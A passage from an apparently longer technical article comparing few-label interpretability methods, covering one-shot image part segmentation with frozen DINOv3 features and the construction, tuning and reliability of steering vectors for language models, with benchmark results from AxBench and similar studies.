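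A later method, DiffewS, fine-tunes the diffusion model Stable Diffusion on labelled outlines. Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method, INSID3, which leaves its network frozen. Both methods had one labelled example and were scored on the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, as a percentage of the area covered by either. On whole objects from the COCO collection, which DiffewS had been trained on, DiffewS scored 71.3 and INSID3 scored 57.6. On 56 kinds of object part in the PASCAL-Part collection, DiffewS scored 34.0 and INSID3 scored 50.5. These results are weak evidence about diffusion features themselves, because the fine-tuning fitted DiffewS to its training collections.

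### One labelled image and a frozen DINOv3

INSID3 uses DINOv3, a network trained on 1.7 billion images without labels. DINOv3 divides a picture into a grid of small squares called patches and computes an activation for each. Unlike the part graph, INSID3 needs no boxes around whole objects and no tuning for each kind of object.

The user outlines the part in one picture. INSID3 then works in four steps:

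1. It groups similar patches in the new picture into regions.
2. For each patch in the new picture, it finds the most similar patch in the labelled picture. It keeps only regions containing at least one patch whose match falls inside the outline.
3. It averages the activations inside the outline and selects the region most similar to this average.
4. It adds other regions if they resemble both the average and the selected region.

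The second step uses the rest of the labelled picture as negative examples, without any extra labelling. If the user outlines a person's head, the average activation inside the outline also resembles the activations on that person's body. Patches on the body of a person in a new picture should match the labelled person's body better than the head, so INSID3 can exclude them.

Cuttano and colleagues also measured how far a single direction gets. They took the dot product of each patch's activation with the average from the outline and applied the best cut-off they could find:

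| Method | Whole objects (COCO) | Parts (PASCAL-Part) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on similarity to the average | 44.2 | 35.4 |
| Most similar region only, coarse grouping | 50.6 | 31.1 |
| Most similar region only, fine grouping | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Adding regions similar to the average | 54.6 | 48.5 |
| Adding regions similar to the average and the first region | 57.6 | 50.5 |

For parts, the full method scored 15 points higher than the single direction, so DINOv3's activations contained much more information about the part's extent than similarity to one average could recover. The gain came from combining regions, since selecting a single region did little better than the cut-off.

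### When position becomes the confound

DINOv3's activations also represent where each patch lies in the picture. Cuttano and colleagues found that patches on the left of one picture tend to match patches on the left of another, whatever they show. The effect is strongest on plain backgrounds, where there is little else to match. A single labelled picture shows the part in only one place, which makes position a perfect confound. If the handle is on the right of that picture, a patch of bare wall on the right of the next photograph may match it.

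To correct for position, INSID3 runs a picture of random noise through the network. Noise has no objects in it, so the main directions along which its patches differ should represent position. INSID3 removes these directions before comparing two pictures, but keeps them when grouping patches within one picture, where position is useful. The correction added 2.7 points on PASCAL-Part and 3.1 on COCO. Removing too many directions lowered the score, presumably because some also carried information about the objects.

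In *One-Shot Adaptive Segmentation for Scientific Images*, Panchagnula, Davis and Zhu (2026) remove a different direction v, which is the average of the activations outside the outline in the labelled picture, scaled to length 1. They replace each activation x with x − (x · v)v, which has no component along v. The resulting activations locate the object, and a separate segmentation model, SAM, outlines it.

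On 20 images of boiling liquid, this method scored 75.8 and INSID3 scored 42.4. On red blood cells it scored 92.4, against 87.2 for the best competing method. On chest X-rays it scored 39.6, the same as a method without the correction. Panchagnula and colleagues also report that the background's similarity to the target fell from 0.31 to almost zero in the boiling images, but the subtraction nearly guarantees this. A more informative measure, the contrast between target and background relative to noise, rose only from 2.74 to 2.97.

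INSID3 scored 30.4 on chest X-rays in their tests, while Cuttano and colleagues reported 78.8 for it, also on chest X-rays. Differences in the images or the set-up can evidently matter more than the choice of method, so a user should test any of these methods on a few pictures from the intended setting.

### More than one labelled image

A few more outlines improve INSID3's results, but by varying amounts. *FROST* (2026) reports that going from one labelled image to three raised its score from 39.6 to 44.4 on PACO-Part, which has 303 kinds of object part, and from 50.5 to 62.4 on skin lesions. The score of SegGPT, a model trained on labelled outlines, fell from 17.7 to 15.0 on PACO-Part, so extra examples do not help every method.

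Averaging the examples can waste some of them, because the average of a handle seen from the side and one seen from the front may resemble neither. *DINO-KNN* (2026) instead stores every labelled patch, so each view of the handle stays separate, much like the templates in a part graph. After correcting for position, it gives each new patch the label of its nearest stored patches. It can also label several parts at once, while INSID3 produces one outline at a time.

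Training a larger network on top of DINOv3 can lose much of the saving in labels. In *Exploiting DINOv3-Based Self-Supervised Features for Robust Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation*, Xu, Udupa and colleagues (2026) kept DINOv3 frozen and used heart scans to train a decoder, a network that turns DINOv3's activations into outlines. Accuracy fell sharply as they reduced the training samples from 20 to 2. They suspect this happened because the decoder starts with random weights and has to learn everything from those samples.

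Xu and colleagues alter DINOv3's activations instead of the training pictures. They argue that the usual remedy, adding altered copies of the pictures (for example with noise or a different brightness), does little here because the activations hardly change and the decoder receives nearly the same input again.

### Patches on the edge of a part

A patch on the edge of a handle also contains pixels from the mug or the background. *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* (Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, separates these pixels again. Of the 26,459 patches examined, all on objects whose parts people had outlined, 21.9% contained more than one part.

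The activations of patches near a boundary tended to match a single part less clearly. A patch's distance from the boundary had a moderate correlation (0.36) with the gap between its best and second-best matching parts, so boundaries explain only some of the unclear patches. But unclear patches are concentrated near boundaries, where an accurate outline depends on telling the parts apart.

Thin parts are the hardest to locate. DINOv2's patches are 14 pixels wide, so an upright section of handle 20 pixels wide has only a 6/14 chance, or about 43%, of containing a whole column of patches. Otherwise, every patch on that section also includes something else. Enlarging the photograph around the cup before running the network reduces the problem by making the handle wider in pixels.

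Rawlekar and colleagues take the boundaries from the picture itself. Their method divides the object into small regions along lines of strong contrast, averages the activations within each region and groups similar regions into parts. On photographs of birds divided into four parts, agreement with human outlines rose from 32.8 to 53.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect. The method uses no part labels, so somebody still has to indicate which part is the handle. It also has trouble where contrast is weak, as with a white handle on a white mug, or where shadows create false edges.

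## Changing the output: steering vectors

Probes, CAVs and part models only read a network's activations, while a steering vector changes the output. For a language model, the usual procedure for making and using one has four steps:

1. Collect contrast pairs, for example a question with a humorous answer and the same question with a plain one.
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations at one layer, either at the token that gives the answer or as an average over the whole answer.
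3. Subtract the second activation from the first in each pair and average the differences. With n pairs, v = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻), which is the same difference of means that serves as the simplest probe.
4. While the model writes, replace that layer's activation h with h + λv at chosen tokens, and adjust the multiple λ until the behaviour appears without spoiling the text.

Many studies use multiple-choice questions because they make it easy to measure how the vector shifts the model between two answers. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised which answer had the letter A so that the vector would not just favour that letter. They chose the layer by trying all of them on validation examples. Layer 13 worked well for most behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, as did layer 21 in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

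### Choosing the tokens and the strength

Tan and colleagues added the vector only at the last token. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered from the last token of the prompt onwards, including the answer. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes schedules between these two, such as steering at constant strength over the first k tokens, or at a strength that shrinks to zero as the text goes on. Brief steering can have a lasting effect because the model's first words become part of the input for the later ones.

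With λ = 1, the vector moves the average activation of the negative examples exactly onto that of the positive ones. The same λ can be weak for one behaviour and strong for another, since v itself may be short or long. The size of activations also varies enormously between models. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average variance per entry of about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, therefore set the strength as a fraction c of the average activation length μ at that layer:

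h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖.

If activations have an average length of 50, c = 0.1 adds a vector of length 5.

A steering vector has no effect if its strength is too low and degrades the text if it is too high. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), people still tune the strength ad hoc. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) tested eight strengths at each of 28 layers, from 0.05 to 0.5 times the length of the activation vector, to move a story between calm and stormy prose. High strengths in the middle layers controlled the style best but made the text less coherent. Moving from calm to stormy prose was easier than the reverse, so a user who needs both directions has to test both.

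A binary search needs fewer trials. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), the search starts with strengths from 0 to 10 and tries 5. If the text is more coherent than the target, the search continues between 5 and 10, and otherwise between 0 and 5. Ten halvings narrow the range to less than 0.01. The search works only if coherence falls steadily as the strength rises.

Fluent text can still have changed in ways nobody wanted. Sadeghi and Becker measured such side effects on neutral sentences by comparing the model's next-token probabilities without steering (p₀) and with it (p₁):

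K = average over sentences of Σ p₀ log(p₀/p₁).

If steering changes the probabilities of two possible next words from 50% each to 60% and 40%, K is about 0.02. Comparing two vectors at the same K is fairer than comparing them at the same λ, because neither can score better just by changing the model's predictions more.

### Steering adds the confound as well

In the striped and plain objects example, the six photographs gave the direction (1, 1/3), where the first entry stands for "striped" and the second for "outdoors". Adding this vector to the activation for a plain object indoors, (0, 0), gives (1, 1/3), so the "outdoors" reading rises a third as much as the "striped" reading. Adding three times the vector (λ = 3) gives (3, 1), which reads as fully outdoors. If the model describes pictures, its output might then include sunshine as well as stripes.

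The same direction worked as a probe on all six photographs because the threshold compensated for the confound. Steering has no threshold, and a smaller λ reduces the stripes and the sunshine in the same proportion. Better examples help, since the contrast pair of a striped and a plain shirt on the same washing line gives the direction (1, 0), and adding it leaves "outdoors" unchanged.

### Why the best probe may steer badly

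The covariance correction reduced the confound's share in this example from a third to about a tenth, but when used for steering it can also add changes unrelated to the concept. In the earlier case where the activation's first entry measures stripes plus brightness and its second measures brightness alone, the best probe was (1, −1), with the −1 cancelling the noise from brightness. A plain, bright picture has the activation (1, 1). Adding (1, −1) to it gives (2, 0), which the later layers decode as very striped and completely dark, because the −1 has removed the brightness. Adding the difference of means, (1, 0), gives (2, 1), which they decode as striped and just as bright as before.

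Sadeghi and Becker tested how much this matters in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They varied the constant ε in the covariance-corrected probe from small values, which give nearly the full correction, to very large ones, which give the difference of means. They then measured how well each direction detected a concept and how strongly it steered the model at a fixed side effect K.

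For both truthfulness and positive sentiment, the best probes used an ε about equal to the average variance within a class and reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best with an ε 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. Directions between them did 27–56% better, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and the steering test used matching texts. The difference of means is therefore a sensible default for steering, even when a better probe is available.

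The best layer for steering can also differ from the best layer for a probe. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the most accurate probe was at layer 27 and the strongest steering was at layer 20. Across three models, the best steering layer was between 48% and 74% of the way through the network, while the best probe layer ranged from 29% to the end.

Sometimes one direction can both detect a behaviour and change it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2-2B, which wraps JSON, a common data format, in code-block marks unless told not to. They subtracted the output weights that favour the marks from those that favour an opening brace. The resulting direction separated wrapped from clean answers, and adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the marks every time. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

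Steering was harder with made-up names. The model often invents an answer when asked for the capital of Norlandia, a country that doesn't exist. From layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly separated questions about made-up things from questions about real ones, but adding the difference of means between the two kinds of question made the model invent more answers. Galeone and colleagues had more success with a direction that favours cautious first words, such as "Unfortunately", over confident ones. It reduced the rate of invented answers from about 70% to about 40%, and the model still answered all 50 questions about real things.

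Sadeghi and Becker also tried to make models admit ignorance, and the difference of means worked for them. They labelled each question by whether the model answered it correctly in any of six attempts. The model had declined to answer most of the questions it never got right. Their vector therefore mainly separated "about to decline" from "about to answer correctly", while Galeone and colleagues' vector separated fictional subjects from real ones. This probably explains much of the difference in results, though the models and questions also differed. It suggests labelling examples by the output the user wants rather than by the situation that calls for it.

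The effect depended on the model's confidence, measured by how often it repeated an answer when asked again. Steering made the model decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often, depending on the model, on questions where it seldom repeated its wrong answer, but only 2 to 5 points more often where it repeated the wrong answer consistently. It also declined 1 to 7 points more often on questions it had answered correctly. Steering rarely replaced a wrong answer with a correct one, and a random vector did so about as often.

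Galeone and colleagues tried to predict whether a probe's direction will steer the model from its cosine similarity to a direction that does. A low similarity doesn't rule out steering, because the direction that removed the code-block marks was nearly at right angles to the difference of means for the same behaviour. The cosine of only 0.12 for made-up names therefore doesn't settle whether that probe's direction will steer, and the user has to add the vector and look at the output.

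### Fitting a vector to one example

Gradient descent can search directly for a vector that produces the desired output. The user writes a prompt x and a desired answer with tokens y₁ to y_m, keeps the model frozen and changes only v, in small steps that reduce

L₊(v) = −Σₖ log P(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁; v).

P is the probability that the steered model gives to each token of the desired answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the loss is 2.41. Raising the second probability to 0.6 lowers the loss to 1.31. For an answer the user wants to prevent, the loss is

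L₋(v) = −Σₖ log(1 − P(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁; v)).

A token of the unwanted answer adds 2.30 to this loss at a probability of 0.9 and only 0.11 at a probability of 0.1.

Dunefsky and Cohan showed in 2025 that a vector fitted to a single example could change a language model's behaviour on other inputs. Shi, Yang and Liu (2026), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, adapted Dunefsky and Cohan's objective to models that describe images. They wanted LLaVA-v1.5 to stop mentioning objects that aren't in the picture. Their example was a photograph of giraffes with two descriptions, both written by the model. The desired one mentions two giraffes, and the unwanted one adds an ostrich. They fitted a vector of 4,096 numbers and added it to the activations of all image tokens at one layer.

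Many vectors fit a single example equally well, so Shi and colleagues also penalised the distance between v and a reference vector. To get the reference, they had an image generator draw a picture from the model's description of the photograph. They then subtracted a multiple of the model's activations on the generated picture from a multiple of its activations on the photograph. The result should point away from whatever the model had made up.

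On 500 other photographs, the share of sentences with an invented object fell from 53.0% to 28.8%, while the share of real objects that the model mentioned fell only from 81.0% to 77.3%. Another method, which retrains the model, reduced the share of sentences with an invented object further, to 18.1%, but the model then mentioned only 59.2% of the real objects.

Shi and colleagues chose the one example by having the model describe many pictures several times and picking the picture whose descriptions varied most in quality. To score the descriptions, they needed to know which objects each picture contained, so the method used more labelling than a single pair. With ten randomly chosen examples, the vectors removed invented objects about as well, but the model mentioned 67% of the real objects on average, against 78% with the chosen example.

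The benefit also depended on the task, the model and the strength of the vector. Shi and colleagues warn that for questions with fixed answers, the vector can easily overfit and make the model always say "yes" or always "no". Qwen2-VL, a newer model that invented fewer objects to begin with, improved much less than LLaVA. Its average of two error rates fell from 14.9% to 13.3%, while LLaVA's fell from 33.5% to 18.3%. Multiplying the vector by less than 1 reduced invented objects at every layer, but multiplying it by more than 1 increased them at layers 10 to 22.

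More examples don't guarantee that a fitted vector will work in new situations. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used 48,000 examples to fit a vector that made a language model imitate a small network's calculation on four whole numbers. The vector worked for new numbers but failed when the same kind of numbers were written as English words, apparently because it was fitted only to digits.

Validation examples can show when to stop fitting. In *How to get the best and fairest performance* (2026), researchers improved a frozen speech recogniser for particular groups of speakers. They started with a vector of zeros at each layer and fitted all the vectors together for 500 steps. Every 33 steps, they measured the error rate on validation recordings, mostly from speakers not in the training set, and kept the vectors with the lowest rate. A similar check would catch a vector that has overfitted to one voice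 or one photograph of giraffes.

### How often steering fails

A steering vector can work as intended on average and still have the opposite effect on many inputs. Tan and colleagues tested steering on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them with 1,000 questions about one opinion or personality trait. They used 40% of each set to compute the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% for testing. For each test question, they measured the logit difference at seven multiples of the vector, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line. The logit difference is the log of the odds of the answer that matches the opinion or trait against the other answer. Raising it from 0 to 2 raises the chance of the matching answer from 50% to 88%, if the model chooses only between the two. A negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on that question.

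The slopes varied widely within every set. In several sets, almost half the questions had negative slopes. Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. For some behaviours, the vector worked much better when the matching answer was A, and for others when it was B. In many sets, its effect also differed between "Yes" and "No" answers. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters and words in the training pairs, so a simple confound in the vector does not explain these differences. The model was easier to push towards some answers than others.

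The results for the two models were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between their average slopes on the same sets. How well steering works therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour and its examples than on the model. Vectors also carried over fairly well when Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, but less well when the model behaved very differently under the new instructions. This is a drawback because people often use steering to get behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

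In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether better training prompts make steering vectors more reliable, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of questions. A training prompt could include the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. They tried all seven combinations with at least one of these parts, since without any of them the positive and negative prompts would be identical. For each combination and each set, they computed a vector from 250 pairs of prompts and tested it on 500 other questions.

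All seven kinds of prompt had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly the best. With every kind, steering moved roughly a third of the test questions the wrong way, though the share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets. Vectors from different kinds of prompt often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

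### A check to run before steering

Braun and colleagues found that the training pairs help predict how well steering works. Steering worked better when the differences within the pairs pointed in similar directions and when the positive and negative activations overlapped less along the vector.

A simple measure of agreement is R, the average length of the differences divided by the length of their average. The differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) each have length 3.16 and their average is (3, 0), so R = 1.05. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same length but mostly cancel, leaving an average of (1, 0), so R = 3.16. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's thesis on the same 36 sets, R was close to 2 for the sets that were easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest.

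Those figures come from 500 pairs per set and would be misleading for ten. If n differences have equal lengths and are all at right angles to each other, they have nothing in common, and R = √n. That is 22 for 500 pairs but only 3.2 for ten, which looks like moderate agreement. With few pairs, it is better to average the cosine similarities between every two differences, which gives about 0 for unrelated differences however many there are. With many differences of equal length, an R of 2 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.25, and an R of 4 to 0.06.

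A user can therefore check a set of pairs as follows:

1. Write all the pairs in the same format and compute the difference for each.
2. Average the cosine similarity between differences from different pairs. A value near 0.25 or above is promising, and a value near 0.06 or below suggests that one vector won't be enough.
3. Take the dot product of every activation with v and see how far the positive and negative examples overlap.
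4. Steer a few dozen new inputs and count how many move the wrong way.

The thresholds are rough because they come from one model and multiple-choice questions. Using one format matters because adding the same instruction to every positive prompt makes the differences agree more. In the thesis, this made the vectors stable with as few as ten pairs but did not make them steer better. Measuring agreement also can't detect a confound that all the pairs share, such as humorous answers always being longer than plain ones.

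More pairs make the vector more stable. For most sets in the thesis, vectors from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from all 500, and 150 pairs raised this to 0.95. The behaviours easiest to steer needed fewer pairs. If adding pairs keeps changing the vector, the examples may cover several behaviours that need separate vectors.

### Traits from a short description

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which require no labelled examples from the user. A description of the trait in ordinary language is enough (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). For "humorous", the description might be "prefers playful or comic wording".

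Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a version of this method. They generated 100 positive answers by combining 20 questions with five phrasings of an instruction to show the trait, and used opposite instructions for the negatives. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. They kept only answers that passed on both, averaged the activations over each answer and subtracted the negative average from the positive one. This saves the user a lot of work, but what counts as humorous then depends on the two models. A user who means dry understatement may get a vector for puns, and should read some of the answers before using it.

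They also tested how early in training these vectors become available, using saved versions of the language model OLMo-3-7B. For some traits, such as impoliteness, they could extract a working vector after only 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early versions also steered the finished chat model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the vectors from the end of pretraining. Humour came much later and was still weak at the end of pretraining. A short description can only bring out a trait that the model has already learned to express.

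Many traits leave little room for steering because the model already shows them. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) scored 53 traits in two models from 0 to 100, with and without steering. They called a trait steerable if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable and 24 were already strong, including empathy and all nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness. In gpt-oss-20b, only 18 were steerable. Exaggeration was among the traits that rose most. The judge for these scores was gpt-oss-20b, which Zeng and colleagues compared with another judge on only three traits.

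Adding a correct vector may strengthen a trait only slightly if the trait is already strong. Subtracting the vector is a better test, because the trait then has room to fall. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a small gain for "dependable", which had little room to rise, and reports that subtracting vectors effectively suppressed traits.

Combining traits is less predictable. Zeng and colleagues added two vectors at once, both at full strength, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Some pairs of steerable traits weakened each other so much that both scores fell by more than 20 points. This never happened when one of the two was a trait the model already showed. Part of the problem may be the length of the combined vector, since two vectors of equal length at right angles sum to one 1.4 times as long. Lower strengths might work better.

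Adding even one trait vector can bring in another trait. *PERSONA* found that the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" point in partly similar directions, probably because texts often describe nervous people as distracted or clumsy. If two such vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding the first raises the reading for the second by 0.3. Someone who wants a character to be nervous but careful needs nervous, careful answers as the positive examples and calm, careful answers as the negatives.

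## Choosing among the methods

Recognising, locating and changing are different jobs, so the job rules out some methods before accuracy comes into it.

| | Linear probe | Concept activation vector | Filter-based part model | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it returns | A score for whether the concept is present | A measure of whether a class depends on the concept | The position of a part | A changed output |
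| Labels in the main studies | 100 to 1,000 texts per concept | 30 to 70 pictures, or 50 pairs, per concept | 3 to 12 boxes per part | 250 to 500 pairs, sometimes one |
| What the model must already have | A layer where a weighted sum separates the concept | The same, and an output to test | Filters that respond at a steady distance from the part | A direction that later layers turn into the behaviour |
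| Running cost | One dot product per token | One gradient calculation per input, repeated for hundreds of fits | One run of the network, then a search over thousands of patterns | One vector addition per token |
| Typical failure | Detects a confound, or misses unfamiliar inputs | Gives a stable score for the wrong concept | Settles on something next to the part | Pushes some inputs the wrong way, or spoils the text |

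All four methods need access to the model's activations, so none works on a model available only through a chat window.

### What "few labels" leaves out

The label counts in the table leave out some of what the studies relied on. The study that used three boxes for a part graph, for example, also relied on 1.3 million labelled images and a box around every animal.

Validation labels are often the largest overlooked requirement. In one experiment in *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026) trained text classifiers on 64 labelled examples but gave each method up to 1,024 others for choosing its settings. A user with only 64 labels in total would have little evidence for that choice. If a probe is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 9 percentage points on 20 validation examples and about 1 point on 1,024. Twenty examples are therefore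 too few to choose between two layers whose accuracies differ by 3 points.

Steering also requires rating outputs at several strengths to choose one. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 144 training examples per concept, plus 70 ratings from a language model, which scored answers to five instructions at each of 14 strengths. GPT-4o-mini wrote the 72 positive examples for less than half a cent in total. Labels from a larger model cost almost nothing, but the vector then represents the concept as that model labels it.

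### Detection and steering on the same concepts

AxBench tests both jobs on the same concepts. It uses the instruction-following versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with two layers per model and 500 concepts per layer. The concepts are descriptions of SAE features, such as code that contains syntax errors. The detection test has about 72 texts per concept. Some of the negative texts use a related word in another sense, such as a text about a savings bank when the concept is river banks.

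For steering, a language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept (c), how relevant it is to the instruction (r) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f), or 0 if any rating is 0. An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
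|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (a small trained edit to the activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model and 20 concepts only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector fitted for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
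| LAT (main direction of differences between random pairs) | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA (main direction of variation among positives) | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector fitted only to produce the positive answers | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The linear probe detected concepts about as well as the difference of means, but its average steering score was less than half as high, at 0.098. Since the lowest score above 0 is 1, at most about 10% of the answers steered with the probe's direction were acceptable on all three ratings. This agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best probe directions often steer badly. Using the training labels to choose the SAE feature that best detected each concept raised the detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly.

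The detection scores warrant some caution because word counts alone reached 0.914. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so vocabulary and style probably revealed many of the labels.

### Better features and better vectors

Part of the SAEs' poor result came from the choice of features. The features' descriptions, written by a language model, mostly reflect the inputs that activate them. According to *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), most features either respond clearly to a concept in the input or have a clear effect on the output, but few do both. Keeping only features with a strong effect on the output nearly tripled the SAE steering score on Gemma-2-9B.

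In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) replaced the automatic descriptions with labels from people. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature in two layers of Gemma-2-9B, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active. They looked for tags that this share predicted well, dropped features with little effect on the output and kept the 50 best matches.

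On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored about 0.6 on this model. SAEs had originally scored 0.14 to 0.19, so this is a large improvement. But LoRA was a weak baseline, since LoReFT had scored about 0.77 on the same model and prompting about 1.07. Prompting still did better than the SAE features in the new experiment.

The improvement also took many more labels. Each tag needed at least 50 posts, plus all the posts without it as negatives. To set each feature's steering strength, Jørgensen and Hansen generated answers to 20 instructions at 20 strengths and had GPT-4o rate all 400. They also kept only the tags that matched a feature well. A user's own concept may have no matching feature, so the result doesn't show how well SAEs would steer towards the concepts in AxBench. Removing the check on a feature's output effect made little difference,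 which suggests that the better labels accounted for most of the improvement.

Changing how the vector is fitted has helped even more. *Steer Like the LLM* starts from a prompt that already produces the behaviour and fits a vector to reproduce the prompt's effect on the activations. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a vector fitted this way scored 0.903 on AxBench, against 0.322 for the difference of means. The same method scored only 0.311 on the 2B model. The best version steers at every layer and adjusts the strength for each token, because a prompt changes some tokens' activations a lot and others hardly at all. It scored 1.120 on the 9B model, against 1.075 for prompting. On the 2B model it scored 0.871, against 0.731 for prompting, but its answers were noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

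A steering vector can now do slightly better than a prompt, but fitting it took 72 answers per concept from a larger model. Using both may be more practical. On a test of formatting instructions, Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% with a prompt alone and 93.1% with a prompt and a fitted vector, with almost no loss of coherence. Other models lost some coherence with the combination.

### Concept vectors and probes on company reports

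Hazenoot and colleagues compared their linear probe, which has a stage for combining layers, with the Recursive Feature Machine. They used both methods to get directions from the same labelled sentences about environmental, social and governance matters. The Recursive Feature Machine fits a non-linear classifier to each layer's activations and takes the directions along which the classifier's predictions change most. Hazenoot and colleagues call these directions concept vectors, but the directions are not CAVs in Kim and colleagues' sense.

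With 1,000 training sentences and 500 test sentences, the probe was more accurate than the best single concept vector for all four language models and all three topics, by 4.3 percentage points on average. The difference was statistically significant in five of the twelve comparisons. With 100 labels, the probe was at least as accurate as the concept vector with 1,000 in seven of the twelve. The probe's accuracy also depended less on the wording around the sentence. Changing the governance prompt moved the concept vectors' accuracy by 7 to 9 points, about twice as much as the last-token probe's.

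The concept vectors were quicker to compute, with a median of 12 minutes per model and topic compared with 43 for the probe, but they had no advantage in measuring how much of a text was about the topic. In artificial paragraphs of ten sentences, the rank correlation between the score and the number of relevant sentences was 0.82 to 0.93 for a probe on averaged activations and 0.41 to 0.83 for the average of five concept vectors.

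Classifiers that other researchers had fine-tuned for each topic were still the most accurate, at 95.7%, 93.4% and 89.7%. The best probes were 0.6, 1.2 and 3.3 points behind. Logistic regression on the output of an embedding model, which turns a text into one list of numbers, reached 94.3%, 92.5% and 83.6%. It is simpler than probing and needs no choice of layer.

### When to use a prompt or fine-tuning

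If an instruction can state the behaviour exactly, a prompt is usually the better choice. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on five simple requirements, such as writing in lower case or using no commas. Prompted models met the requirements 90–96% of the time. The best steering method for each model met them 28–39% of the time, although the steering vectors came from 1,014 pairs of prompts with and without the instruction. No steering method got a model to end with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!".

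The other tests gave less clear results. The best steering method solved between two and nine more maths problems out of 280 than the unsteered model, which is too few to be sure of an improvement. Prompting lowered the score on two of the three models. In the test of shortening reasoning, a prompt cut the length by 30% on Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy fell from 50.6% to 47.2%. A probe direction cut the length by 23%, and accuracy fell to 33.8%.

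Fine-tuning becomes more attractive as labels accumulate, though the kind of fine-tuning matters. Uddin and colleagues compared it with a classifier on a frozen language model, RoBERTa-large. Their classifier places each text in several sentences with a blank to fill, such as "It was ...", and combines activations from 12 layers with the model's own predictions for the blank. Prompt-based fine-tuning uses one such sentence and adjusts all the weights. The table gives average accuracy:

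| Method | 11 tasks used in development, 16 labels per class | 6 new tasks, 16 labels per class | 6 new tasks, 8,192 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, many prompts and layers | 90.0% | 63.8% | 73.9% |
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 84.7% | 61.4% | 74.3% |
| LoRA | 86.2% | 61.3% | 73.7% |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | 90.5% | 65.2% | 75.2% |

The frozen model did better than ordinary fine-tuning when labels were scarce, and prompt-based fine-tuning did best on average in all three columns. With 64 labels, a simple probe (logistic regression on the last layer) reached 77.3% on the development tasks, while the frozen model's predictions for the blank reached 87.3% without any fitted classifier. The better frozen classifier needs 17 runs of the model per text, while a fine-tuned model needs one.

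### When to use internal features

Prompting had an advantage in both steering benchmarks, AxBench and RealControlBench, because every target starts as a written description. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the model in AxBench had been trained to follow such instructions. The results therefore provide little evidence about concepts that people recognise but can't describe.

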